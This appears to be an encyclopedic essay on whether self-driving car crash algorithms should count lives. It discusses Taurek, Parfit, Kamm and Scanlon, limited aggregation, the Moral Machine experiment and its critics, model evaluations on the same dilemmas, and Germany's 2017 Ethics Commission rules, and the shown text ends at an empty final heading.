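# Counting lives in self-driving car dilemmas: the Moral Machine, Germany's rules and the case against aggregation

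## Why is it disputed that a car should save the greater number?

A crash algorithm is the part of a self-driving car's software, explicit or implicit, that determines how the car behaves when it cannot avoid a collision. Suppose the brakes fail, and the car will kill three people if it stays on course or one if it swerves. All four are strangers to the people who built the car, none has done anything wrong, and the two sides differ only in number. Should the car swerve because fewer people would die?

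Engineers make this choice long before the crash, and they make it for every car that runs the software, so they are setting a general rule about people they will never meet. They may do so without noticing, since a car programmed always to hold its lane will kill the three. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes a similar case that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. Someone must program an ambulance in advance, either to rush dying patients to hospital even when that means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so.

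The disagreement rests on an older dispute, the numbers problem, about whether one ought to save more people rather than fewer, other things equal, and why. The answer looks obvious to most people, and the Moral Machine, a very large online experiment from MIT, found a strong public preference for sparing more lives. Germany's Ethics Commission was more cautious in its 2017 rules, and philosophers have since proposed crash algorithms that count people in different ways or hardly at all.

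Philosophers mostly study whether to save the greater number through rescue cases, where nobody has to kill anyone. Collisions complicate the question because saving some people may mean killing others. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one, yet refuse to push a bystander off a bridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. Kamm told Voorhoeve (2009), in *Frances Kamm*, that her objection to pushing has nothing to do with refusing to count lives. She thinks a rescuer should save the five if doing so doesn't require mistreating anyone.

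### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) gives the classic argument against a duty to save the greater number, using a case borrowed from Philippa Foot. Six people will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek denies that the drug's owner has any duty to give it to the five merely because there are more of them.

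Taurek's first argument starts with a case in which the one person, David, owns the drug. Surely David may take it himself, and he wrongs none of the five by doing so. Taurek argues that someone else who owned the drug and cared about David could also give it to him. By contrast, an army doctor whose last supplies are meant for five soldiers could not give them to a friend out of affection, because the doctor has a duty to the soldiers. If merely liking David is enough to release the drug's owner from a duty to the five, there was probably no duty to begin with.

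Taurek's other argument is against the claim that five deaths are worse than one. It is worse for each of the five if the five die, and worse for David if David dies, but nobody suffers a loss five times the size of David's. "Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek writes, and he points out that nobody in a crowd of people with minor headaches has a migraine. He would carry five equally valuable objects out of a burning house rather than one, because he cares about their value to him, and that adds up. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, so he compares losses one person at a time.

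Later writers say that each person in danger has a claim, a moral demand to be spared a harm, which is stronger when the harm to that person is worse. Aggregation means adding up the harms or claims of different people so that many can outweigh one. Taurek's position is anti-aggregation, meaning that we may not add up different people's claims and must compare them one by one. Since all six claims are equal, he would toss a coin between the two groups. This equal-chance lottery gives each person a fifty per cent chance. He would do the same for fifty people against one.

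Taurek says he would toss a coin to express equal concern, but he leaves the rescuer free to save either group outright. Many philosophers misreport this as a duty to toss a coin, as Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One*.

Taurek also allows that numbers can sometimes matter. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship is midway between them. Taurek grants that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship belongs to all the islanders, and they could have agreed beforehand to a policy of saving the most people, since nobody knew where he would be on the day and the policy gave each of them the best chance. This is an ex ante argument, which holds that a rule is acceptable to everyone because it lowers each person's risk before anyone knows who will be a victim. Nobody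 has to concede that his own death would matter less. But the argument fails if the southerners already know that they live in the south, because the policy then gives them less than it gives the northerners for the same investment, and Taurek thinks they could fairly object.

### Parfit's reply

A year later, in *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answered the argument from David's ownership by observing that some permissions belong only to the person who would bear the loss. Even if a man may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life, it does not follow that a bystander, who loses nothing either way, may save that man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts this inference, but few readers will, and without it David's right to save himself has no bearing on what a neutral rescuer should do. Parfit answered the argument from friendship in a similar way. Losing someone we love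 harms us greatly, and a duty to strangers can lapse when fulfilling it would harm us that much.

Parfit then argued that suffering can be added up across people. Taurek understands that a person who has fifty headaches suffers more than a person who has one. If the fifty headaches are spread over fifty people, there is still more suffering than in one headache, although no single person feels it all. A person who has fifty headaches does not feel them all at one moment either. The fact that no one suffers the sum therefore does not show that there is no sum. Taurek is left with only the moral claim that a million people in pain is no worse than one person in pain. Parfit could think of no one else who held this view except the writer C. S. Lewis.

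Parfit objected less strongly to tossing a coin. Giving David a chance has some value, he thought, as would tossing a coin to decide between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. But in both cases the possible loss outweighs that value. David's position is bad luck, and a coin toss would only redistribute the bad luck. Parfit's closing lines, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," became the most quoted in the debate.

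Muñoz uses an analogy with voting to argue that counting people equally does not require saving the greater number. Under majority rule, swapping the names of two voters never changes the result, so nobody has special influence. The same holds under unanimity rule, where every voter has a veto. Saving the greater number resembles majority rule. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, because no group, however large, can outvote one dissenter whose life is at stake. Each person counts for one in both systems, and they differ only in whether an extra vote must break a tie. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view close to incredible, and conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will settle the matter. That seems a fair reading of the debate so far. Parfit showed that Taurek's arguments do not require anyone to give up counting, but this does not prove that one must count.

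### Breaking the tie

Parfit was content to add losses together. Kamm and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon wanted his verdict without the addition, partly because Scanlon's theory, contractualism, makes the rightness of a principle depend on the objections that single individuals could raise to it. Their tie-breaker argument is easiest to follow in the cases that Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, uses to test it:

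1. Alan alone needs a medicine. The rescuer must save him.
2. Bob needs it too, and there is enough for only one of them. Bob's claim balances Alan's, and the rescuer may now save either.
3. Christine joins Bob, and the medicine will now save either Alan alone or both Bob and Christine. If the rescuer may still choose either side, or toss a coin, everything goes on as if Christine were not there. She can complain that her life has been given no weight.
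4. Bob's claim had the power to change what the rescuer must do, and Christine's claim is just as strong. Alan and Bob balance one against one, so Christine's claim decides the matter, and the rescuer must save her and Bob.

No step relies on two deaths being worse than one, and the only person who complains is Christine.

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument combines claims after all. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, sets out and endorses this objection. A rescuer who compared Alan's claim with Bob's and then with Christine's, one at a time, would find two ties and no winner. Christine's claim breaks the tie only if Bob's already balances Alan's, which means combining two claims against one. Rahul Kumar has answered that Bob makes no joint claim with Christine and is simply lucky to be in her company. That may explain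 why Bob gets rescued, but not why Alan's claim should be cancelled against Bob's before anyone compares it with Christine's.

Step 3 is also doubtful. Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference even if the rescuer is free to choose, because anyone who saves Bob must now save her too. A lottery weighted by group size would give her more weight than that without guaranteeing her rescue. With two people against one, the pair would get a two-thirds chance and Alan one third. Jens Timmermann defended such a lottery in 2004, and Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, likewise denies that one must choose between always saving more people and tossing a fair coin. Every extra person shifts the odds, so no one can complain of being ignored. Scanlon's answer was that once the rescuer has given each claim its due, there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". On Doggett's reading,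 the fact that Christine is dying is a reason to save her, and holding a draw about her fate is a poor response to it. This is plausible, but it assumes that her claim should settle the outcome rather than the odds, which is the point in dispute.

Strict one-by-one comparison can also lead in a circle. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines four people with all their limbs paralysed, and three pills. Each of the first three people would regain both arms from one pill and nothing from a second. The fourth would regain one limb per pill, up to three. If the fourth person starts with all the pills and one is moved to each of the others in turn, every move gives someone two limbs and leaves the fourth with one fewer, so every move is an improvement. But when the final distribution is compared directly with the first, the fourth person has the strongest single claim,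 because he stands to regain three limbs and nobody else more than two. He should therefore get all the pills back, which means that every option loses to some other option. Defenders of the method reply that the circle comes from using it in a way they never proposed.

### Lives and headaches

Adding up harms without restriction also leads to an odd conclusion. If a death has a weight of one million and a minor headache has a weight of one, then a million and one headaches outweigh a death, and a rescuer should let someone die to prevent them. Hardly anyone believes this, although it follows from the same arithmetic that supports the nearly universal belief that five deaths outweigh one.

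Limited aggregation is the attempt to let five deaths outweigh one while denying that any number of headaches could outweigh a death. It allows summing claims only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. In the version that Voorhoeve (2014) calls Aggregate Relevant Claims, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, a decision-maker discards the claims that fail this test, adds up the rest on each side and satisfies the side with the larger total. When five deaths compete with one, each of the five claims is as strong as its rival, so all of them count and together they outweigh the one. When headaches compete with a death, each headache has only a millionth of the death's weight, so all of them are discarded, however many there are. Harms of intermediate severity can still count, and Voorhoeve holds that one ought to save a large number of people from being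 permanently bedridden rather than save one from death.

Scanlon had already suggested a relation of "relevance" between harms. He needed one because, as Zhang (2024) points out in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, if enough cases of paraplegia can tie with a death, something has to stop headaches from doing so too. The best-known difficulty is to say what makes a harm relevant, beyond the fact that the line matches our intuitions. Zhang complains that Scanlon never does. Parfit had seen part of the problem in 1978. Agony is not infinitely worse than a minor pain, since anyone would choose the agony over enough minor pains in his own life, so the line cannot simply mark where the total harm becomes greater. He thought people might be responding to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, or that the urgency of a claim might differ from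 the badness of an outcome.

Voorhoeve (2017) replies in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* that a claim counts if and only if one could sympathise with that person's desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. One can sympathise with somebody who wants to escape a lifetime in bed even though a stranger will die, but not with somebody who wants the stranger to die so that he can be rid of a headache. This gives a reason for drawing a line between claims that count and claims that don't, and the reason is close to Taurek's practice of taking up each person's point of view in turn. However, the exact position of the line remains vague.

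A more technical worry, which goes back to Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), is which claim the others should be tested against. Imagine that a dying person and someone with a headache are on one side, and a million people with headaches are on the other. If each claim is tested against the strongest opposing claim, the single headache counts because it faces only headaches, while the million identical headaches don't count because they face a death. Van Gils answers with "sequential claims-matching", which matches opposing claims one after another. The problem does not affect choices in which only deaths are at stake, because equal claims are always relevant to one another.

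### Three deaths against one

When the choice is between three deaths and one, other things equal, the summing views and the tie-breaker argument both support saving the three, but for different reasons. Only the lotteries give the one person a chance of being saved. The last column gives the average number of deaths if a rescuer faced the same choice many times.

| View | Verdict | Chance for the one | Average deaths |
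|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aggregation (Taurek) | Either side is permissible; Taurek would toss a coin | 1/2 with the coin | 2 with the coin |
| Weighted lottery | Draw lots at three to one | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Adding up losses (Parfit) | Save the three, who together would lose more | 0 | 1 |
| Tie-breaker argument (Kamm and Scanlon) | Save the three, since two claims on their side have no counterpart | 0 | 1 |
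| Limited aggregation (Voorhoeve) | Save the three, since all four claims are relevant and three outweigh one | 0 | 1 |

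## What did the Moral Machine find about sparing more lives?

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Researchers at MIT and several other universities opened it to the public in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues found that players strongly preferred to spare more lives. But the game tested this preference only in cases where the main theories that favour saving the greater number agree.

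### How the game worked

In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group, or swerves and kills the other. The player can answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" only by clicking on one of these two outcomes. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from twenty types that include men, women, children, old people, doctors, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of six attributes (number of characters, species, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one that is entirely random. Three more attributes vary in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is sitting in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine attributes give roughly 26 million possible dilemmas.

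Anyone the car hits is certain to die. The website's symbols for injuries and unknown fates appear only in a separate mode where visitors design their own dilemmas. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

### How strong the preference was

To isolate the effect of a single attribute, Awad and colleagues used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure from survey research. For number, the AMCE is the probability that players spare the larger group minus the probability that they spare the smaller one, averaged over everything else that varies. Suppose players face 200 dilemmas about number. In half of them the larger group is crossing on a green light, and in the other half on a red light. With invented figures, the calculation runs like this:

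| Larger group crosses on | Larger group spared | Smaller group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Red | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.30 |
| Both together | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 0.50 |

An AMCE of 0.50 is the difference between how often players spare the larger group and how often they spare the smaller one. Players always spare exactly one of the two groups, so they spare the larger group 75 per cent of the time and the smaller group 25 per cent. It does not mean that half of the players want to save more people.

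In the real data, number had the second-largest effect of the nine attributes, behind sparing humans rather than pets and just ahead of sparing the young rather than the old. The article charts the effect of number without giving a figure, but it gives 0.49 for age. Since number ranks above age, players must have spared the larger group in roughly three out of four dilemmas.

The effect also grew as the number of extra people in the larger group rose from one to four, and with two extra people it was about the same as the overall average. The dilemmas also involved considerations other than number, and larger differences in number outweighed these more often. A player who dislikes swerving, or who blames people for crossing on red, may accept one additional death but not four. The growth therefore does not establish that players were adding up lives, even though one extra person settles the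 matter as firmly as four on the tie-breaker argument.

The average also doesn't show who disagreed with whom. An AMCE of 0.50 could result if three quarters of the players always saved the larger group and the rest never did, or if every player saved it three times out of four. Awad and colleagues did check for divisions between groups among the 492,921 players who filled in a survey about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, conservatives and progressives, and religious and non-religious players all leaned towards sparing more lives.

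### Countries and players

The strength of the preference for sparing more lives varied by country. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses the Moral Machine's country data as a benchmark for AI systems, on a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. Japan scores 0 and the United States 0.68. Players in all 117 ranked countries, including Japan, leaned towards sparing the larger group, so a score of 0 does not mean indifference.

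Players from individualistic countries, where the culture stresses personal freedom and achievement, had a stronger preference for sparing more characters, with a correlation of 0.5 across 87 countries. The preference correlated more weakly, at 0.23, with how well a country upholds the rule of law. Awad and colleagues connect the first result with the value that individualistic cultures place on each separate person. Taurek also started from the separate importance of each person, but he concluded that numbers do not matter. The correlation suggests that most people who think this way conclude, like Parfit, that numbers do matter, though a correlation between countries is weak evidence of how any one player reasoned.

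In countries where players had a stronger preference for sparing more lives, they also tended to have a stronger preference for sparing the young, with a correlation of 0.65. One possible reason is that some players were counting years of life rather than lives. The study was not designed to test this.

The players had chosen to visit the website, so they were not a representative sample of any population. About 70 per cent were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues sorted the American players who had completed the survey by age, sex, income and education. They then weighted each category to match its share in the American Community Survey, a large census survey. This technique, called post-stratification, left the strongest effects in the same order and changed their size very little.

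That is reassuring about the US preference for sparing more lives. But the method assumes, for example, that older women who played the game think like older women who didn't, and the researchers did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries they compared. They also warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

### Why the dilemmas cannot separate the theories

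According to the article's supplementary information, the game generated its dilemmas about number by first picking one to four characters and putting an identical set on each side. It then added at least one more character to one side, which could hold at most five. For example, one side might have a doctor and a boy, and the other a doctor, a boy and a woman.

This is almost exactly the case for which Kamm and Scanlon devised the tie-breaker argument. The two doctors' claims balance each other, as do the two boys', but nobody in the other group balances the woman's claim. Adding up losses and limited aggregation also favour saving the group of three, as both favour the larger group whenever only deaths are at stake. A player who saves the larger group could be following any of these arguments, or none of them.

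Distinguishing full from limited aggregation requires a choice between one grave harm and many small ones, such as killing one pedestrian or bruising a great many. The Moral Machine could not include this choice because death was the only harm in the game. It also could not include a choice between one likely death and several less likely ones, where the claims of the people on each side differ in strength.

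We can learn somewhat more from the game about Taurek's view. If every player had tossed a coin, the AMCE for number would have been zero, but it was far higher. However, the game didn't offer a coin toss, and Taurek allows the rescuer to save either group. A player who thinks both choices are permissible still has to pick one, and may pick the larger group for no weighty reason. So the result shows which outcome players prefer when they have to choose, but not whether they think it would be wrong for the car to save the smaller group.

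The software also drew the extra characters from all twenty types, including the dog and the cat. If each type was equally likely, a single extra character was a pet one time in ten, so in a few of the dilemmas about "more characters", players chose between a man and the same man with a cat. Since players cared much less about pets than about people, this probably made the preference for saving more human lives look slightly weaker than it was. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which adapts the dilemmas to test AI systems, avoids the problem by using the same type of character on both sides.

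### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the game forced players to favour one group. If the only choices are to kill men or to kill women, nobody can say that a car should ignore sex. Bigman and Gray put the same kinds of questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. About half had to choose between two groups, as in the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally.

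When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. Their answers changed when they could also choose equal treatment. In the forced choice, 87.7 per cent saved women rather than men, but with the third option available, 97.9 per cent preferred to treat them equally. About 80 per cent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, even though age had been one of the Moral Machine's strongest effects.

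Bigman and Gray also asked about group size. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to their other seven questions, including the one about age, but not to this one. This is better evidence of a preference for saving more people than the Moral Machine's own figure, because these respondents could choose equal treatment and more of them chose to save the larger group.

It is still not a clean test of Taurek's view. To "treat the lives equally" could mean tossing a coin between a large group and a small one, or ignoring the difference in size. It could also mean counting every person once, which is Parfit's reason for saving the larger group. Someone who agreed with Parfit could therefore have chosen either answer.

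In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car used only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other also used age, sex and status. Nearly 90 per cent chose the first car. This is strong evidence against using personal features, but it doesn't show support for using numbers, because both cars gave weight to saving more people.

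Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the wording had made equality look attractive, because only the first two of the three options mentioned killing. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this worry and run a study with 843 people in which the third option did mention deciding whom to kill. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status, but the reply points out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

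The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, players could use sliders to show how much each attribute ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning that it should not matter. Among the 585,531 people who adjusted at least one slider, answers on the number of lives leaned clearly towards saving more, and the midpoint was not the most common position. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it, but the pattern was the same among those who had moved the slider for number. Both teams' results favour saving more lives, though the teams still disagree about age.

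### When the smaller group is in the car

Before the Moral Machine results appeared, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had asked people more directly about the number of lives at stake, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) report two of these studies alongside their own tests of AI systems in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. In one of the 2016 studies, 182 people considered a car that could either stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or swerve and kill its only passenger. When they imagined themselves as the passenger, 79 per cent judged swerving to be the moral choice, compared with 74 per cent when they imagined somebody else in the car.

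So about a quarter of respondents did not think the car should sacrifice one person for ten. That is similar to the share of Moral Machine choices that spared the smaller group, although the difference in group size was much larger here. The comparison is loose because the one person was always a passenger, and some people may think a car should give its passengers special protection.

The other study raised the number of pedestrians to twenty and put a companion in the car with the respondent. People rated what the car should do on a scale from 0, for protecting the passengers no matter what, to 100, for saving the most lives. They also rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car.

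| Companion in the car | Saving the most lives is appropriate | Would buy a car that saves the most lives | Would buy a car that protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coworker | 66 | about 37 | 41 |
| A family member | 60 | about 27 | 46 |

People approved of cars that save the greater number but were more inclined to buy one that would protect them. They could do so without doubting their moral judgement. On Parfit's view, people are permitted to favour themselves where a neutral rescuer is not, and a buyer is not neutral. The finding creates a practical difficulty for any manufacturer whose crash algorithm counts lives, since customers may buy a different car.

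As in the Moral Machine, every death in these two studies was certain, and nobody could choose a lottery.

### Language models

Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to large language models. Much of this work measures how closely a model matches human answers overall. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 models and variants and found that larger ones came closer to the human averages. But the measure combines all nine attributes, so a model can score well while giving too much or too little weight to the number of lives. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to answer as people of different ages, religions or political views. The models' answers varied far more between these personas than real people's answers vary with the same differences.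 The paper describes typical shifts on six attributes, including age and social status, but not on the number of lives.

Two other tests show the effect of number more clearly, and in both the models varied less than people did. Lu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to choose between one passenger and ten pedestrians, and it judged swerving to be the moral choice every time, whoever was in the car. Ng and Kasneci asked four models, in the languages of four countries, whom a robot should help first, for instance three distressed dementia patients or one. The models often chose the larger group so rigidly that the differences between countries disappeared.

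## Do Germany's rules allow a car to count victims?

While the Moral Machine was still collecting answers, Germany's transport minister asked fourteen people, among them philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and two car executives, to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the group. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. They leave room for software that generally reduces casualties, but they forbid a car to sacrifice one person to save several others. These provisions can conflict, because such software will sometimes reduce casualties by making that sacrifice.

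### Rules 8 and 9

Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It begins by prohibiting any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. This prohibition does not rule out counting victims, since the size of a group is not a personal feature of anyone in it.

The next sentence does concern numbers: "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." The Commission uses "offset" to mean weighing some people's lives against others'. Taken alone, the sentence forbids a car from killing one pedestrian to save three.

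The next sentence seems to contradict this: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." This cautious wording doesn't require manufacturers to write such software, and "may be" falls short of approval. The sentence mentions only injuries, but the Commission's explanation makes clear that deaths count too.

Finally, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. A car therefore must not save its four passengers by swerving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian, even though three fewer people would die. Passengers clearly help create the risk, but the Commission doesn't explain whether a cyclist in the next lane or a pedestrian crossing the road does too.

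Under Rule 8, a choice between one life and another depends on "the actual specific situation", including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can program the answer in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Ethics Commission adds that under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, based on the driver's particular circumstances, and its verdict can't simply be turned into an instruction to programmers.

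In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair illustrates the point with two old cases. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a car that cannot stop in time and will kill somebody whether it goes straight on, left or right. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Kohler would not have punished the driver, and Welzel did not think the official culpable. But both were asking whether to punish someone after the event, and we can excuse the official without wanting a rule that tells every official to do the same.

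So criminal law doesn't settle what the software should do. One reason for excusing a driver, that he has no time to think, doesn't apply to programmers.

### The hijacked plane and the vaccine

The Commission knew that its ban on offsetting and its permission to reduce injuries might seem to conflict. It began its explanation with a judgment of 15 February 2006, in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner. The state may not do this even if the plane is heading somewhere far more people would die, because sacrificing the innocent passengers would treat them as mere instruments for saving others. The Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the ruling, but thought lawmakers should follow it.

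The Ethics Commission argued that crash software is different because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write it. If the software lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure", then it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but is in everyone's interest because it lowers the overall risk of infection. If software meets the equal-risk condition, programming it to minimize the number of people injured or killed could be compatible with the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution. This is an ex ante argument, like the one Taurek allowed for the Coast Guard captain.

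Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, drew the same contrast in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich. He said the plane contains real people we can identify, while crash software is general programming that doesn't classify its victims beforehand.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. The Court was judging a statute, and the legislators who passed it didn't know who would be on a hijacked plane either. And by the time a car swerves, its sensors have found the person it is about to hit. The vaccine comparison has a similar flaw. A doctor giving a vaccine cannot tell who will suffer a rare side effect, and nobody selects that person, whereas a car that counts people selects its victim for being in the smaller group. If the two cases differ, it must be because of the other condition, that everyone's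 risk decreases equally.

The Commission accepted the argument only in part. It refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it called killing or seriously injuring people with automated vehicles "wrong without exception". It added that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others.

An analogy with airbags shows how the Commission hoped to combine these positions. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. In the same way, a manufacturer could be right to install software that will one day wrong somebody. The analogy is convincing for a malfunction, but less so when the software works as designed and kills one person to save three others.

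The Ethics Commission also considered a possible exception. If several lives are "already imminently threatened", it thought it might be reasonable to demand the action that leads to the fewest deaths. But its members reached no consensus on this and recommended further study.

Whether the exception applies depends on who counts as already threatened. Kirchmair applies the passage to cases like Kohler's, in which someone will die whichever way the car goes. But with three people ahead and one to the side, the one is safe until the car swerves, so a strict reading would not permit hitting him. The exception also fits badly with the judgment on the hijacked plane, whose passengers would already have been in mortal danger when the state shot it down. Kirchmair concludes that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation of Rule 9, and the text supports his conclusion.

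### Does everyone's risk fall?

We can test the ex ante argument on a crash in which the car can save either one person or three others. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 1/4 risk of death if the car always saves the three, because she dies only if she is the one person on the other side. Under an equal-chance lottery between the two sides, her risk would be 1/2.

A motorcyclist who usually travels alone might be the single person in four out of five such crashes. If the car always saves the three, her risk is 4/5, so she would prefer a coin toss.

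| What the car does | Risk for someone equally likely to be any of the four | Risk for someone who is the single person four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the three | 25% | 80% |
| Draws lots at three to one | 37.5% | 65% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Saves the one | 75% | 20% |

If *p* is a person's chance of being the one rather than among the three, her risk is *p* when the car saves the three and 1/2 when it tosses a coin. Counting is better for her only if *p* is below 1/2. This is true of most people in these crashes, since three of the four are in the larger group, so the average risk falls. But the Commission's condition was about every road user. The motorcyclist can object for the same reason as Taurek's southern islanders.

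Self-driving cars that count people could make the motorcyclist safer than she is with human drivers, but less safe than she would be with cars that toss a coin. Suppose her yearly risk of death is 10 in 100,000 with human drivers, 4 with cars that count and 3.9 with cars that toss a coin. A defender of counting might reply that she still gains, because self-driving cars will prevent so many ordinary accidents. The Commission may also have had the comparison with human drivers in mind, since its Rule 2 makes approval of self-driving cars depend on their doing less harm than human drivers. But almost any crash algorithm could pass that test, so passing it is no argument for counting.

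### Gogoll and Müller's compulsory rule

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller published a fuller version of the ex ante argument in 2017. Hübner and White (2018) reconstruct and criticise it in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. Gogoll and Müller first imagine that each owner can choose between a car that protects its occupants above all and one that minimises harm to everyone. Each owner is safer in a car that protects its occupants, whatever other owners choose, so selfish owners will choose that car. Owners who would accept some risk for the common good, but not while others exploit them, will eventually do the same. Everyone then ends up worse off than if all the cars had minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even selfish people have a reason to want one compulsory setting.

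Gogoll and Müller choose that setting by assuming that people cannot know which position they will occupy in a future accident, and that they should therefore treat every position as equally likely. A rule that minimises total harm then gives each person the best chance of avoiding harm.

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same mathematics to argue for a utilitarian distribution of resources. If a person has an equal chance of being in each of *N* positions, her expected utility is Σ (1/*N* · *U*ᵢ), where *U*ᵢ is the utility of position *i*. This is the average utility of all the positions, so a self-interested person who knows nothing about her own position will choose the distribution with the highest average.

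Hübner and White point out that Harsanyi imposed ignorance as a moral requirement, to make the choice fair, while Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about drivers. The motorcyclist isn't ignorant in the way Gogoll and Müller assume, so their argument gives her no selfish reason to accept counting. Harsanyi could tell her to set aside what she knows about her habits, but she would then be accepting the rule because it is fair. Someone who rejects aggregation could still ask why fairness requires her to reason as if she might be anyone.

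### The survival lottery

Hübner and White mainly object that the ex ante argument would justify far too much. They compare it with John Harris's survival lottery, a thought experiment from 1975 about a society with perfect transplant surgery. Whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer picks someone at random, and doctors kill that person and use the organs to save the patients. Each citizen is more likely to be saved than killed by this scheme, so everyone has a selfish reason to agree to it in advance, yet almost everyone finds it monstrous.

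Hübner and White argue that the lottery ignores the difference between people involved in an emergency and people who are not. A car should not plough into a roadside café to save a larger number of people on the road. Gogoll and Müller ask in a footnote whether pedestrians should count among the people affected, but their argument provides no principled way to exclude bystanders from the sum, because anyone could turn out to be a bystander.

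Hübner and White offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved. The first comes from Philippa Foot, who held that our duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to help them. On this account, the uninvolved are those who would be unharmed if the car carried on. The second comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought that what people may demand also depends on the background to their situation. She imagined a runaway trolley heading for five railway workmen who knew the danger and received extra pay for it. On the other track was a picnicker whom the mayor had invited there with a promise that it was safe. She argued that if the mayor has to decide, the picnicker has the stronger claim, despite being outnumbered. On this account, the uninvolved are those who have not entered traffic and can reasonably expect to be safe where they are.

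Both accounts forbid the car to hit the person in the café, but they disagree about a car heading for three cyclists that could swerve into a lane with only one. Foot's distinction protects the lone cyclist because he would be unharmed if the car carried on. Thomson's approach lets the car minimise harm among all four cyclists, since they have all entered traffic. Hübner and White don't choose between the accounts. Foot might not have applied her distinction here, because she thought the driver of a runaway tram would be killing people on either track and should therefore kill as few as possible.

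The German rules are ambiguous in the same way. Rule 9's ban on sacrificing people who take no part in creating traffic risks is closer to Thomson's approach, while the passage about lives "already imminently threatened" is closer to Foot's. Whether the car may swerve towards the lone cyclist depends on which of the two passages one follows.

### What became law

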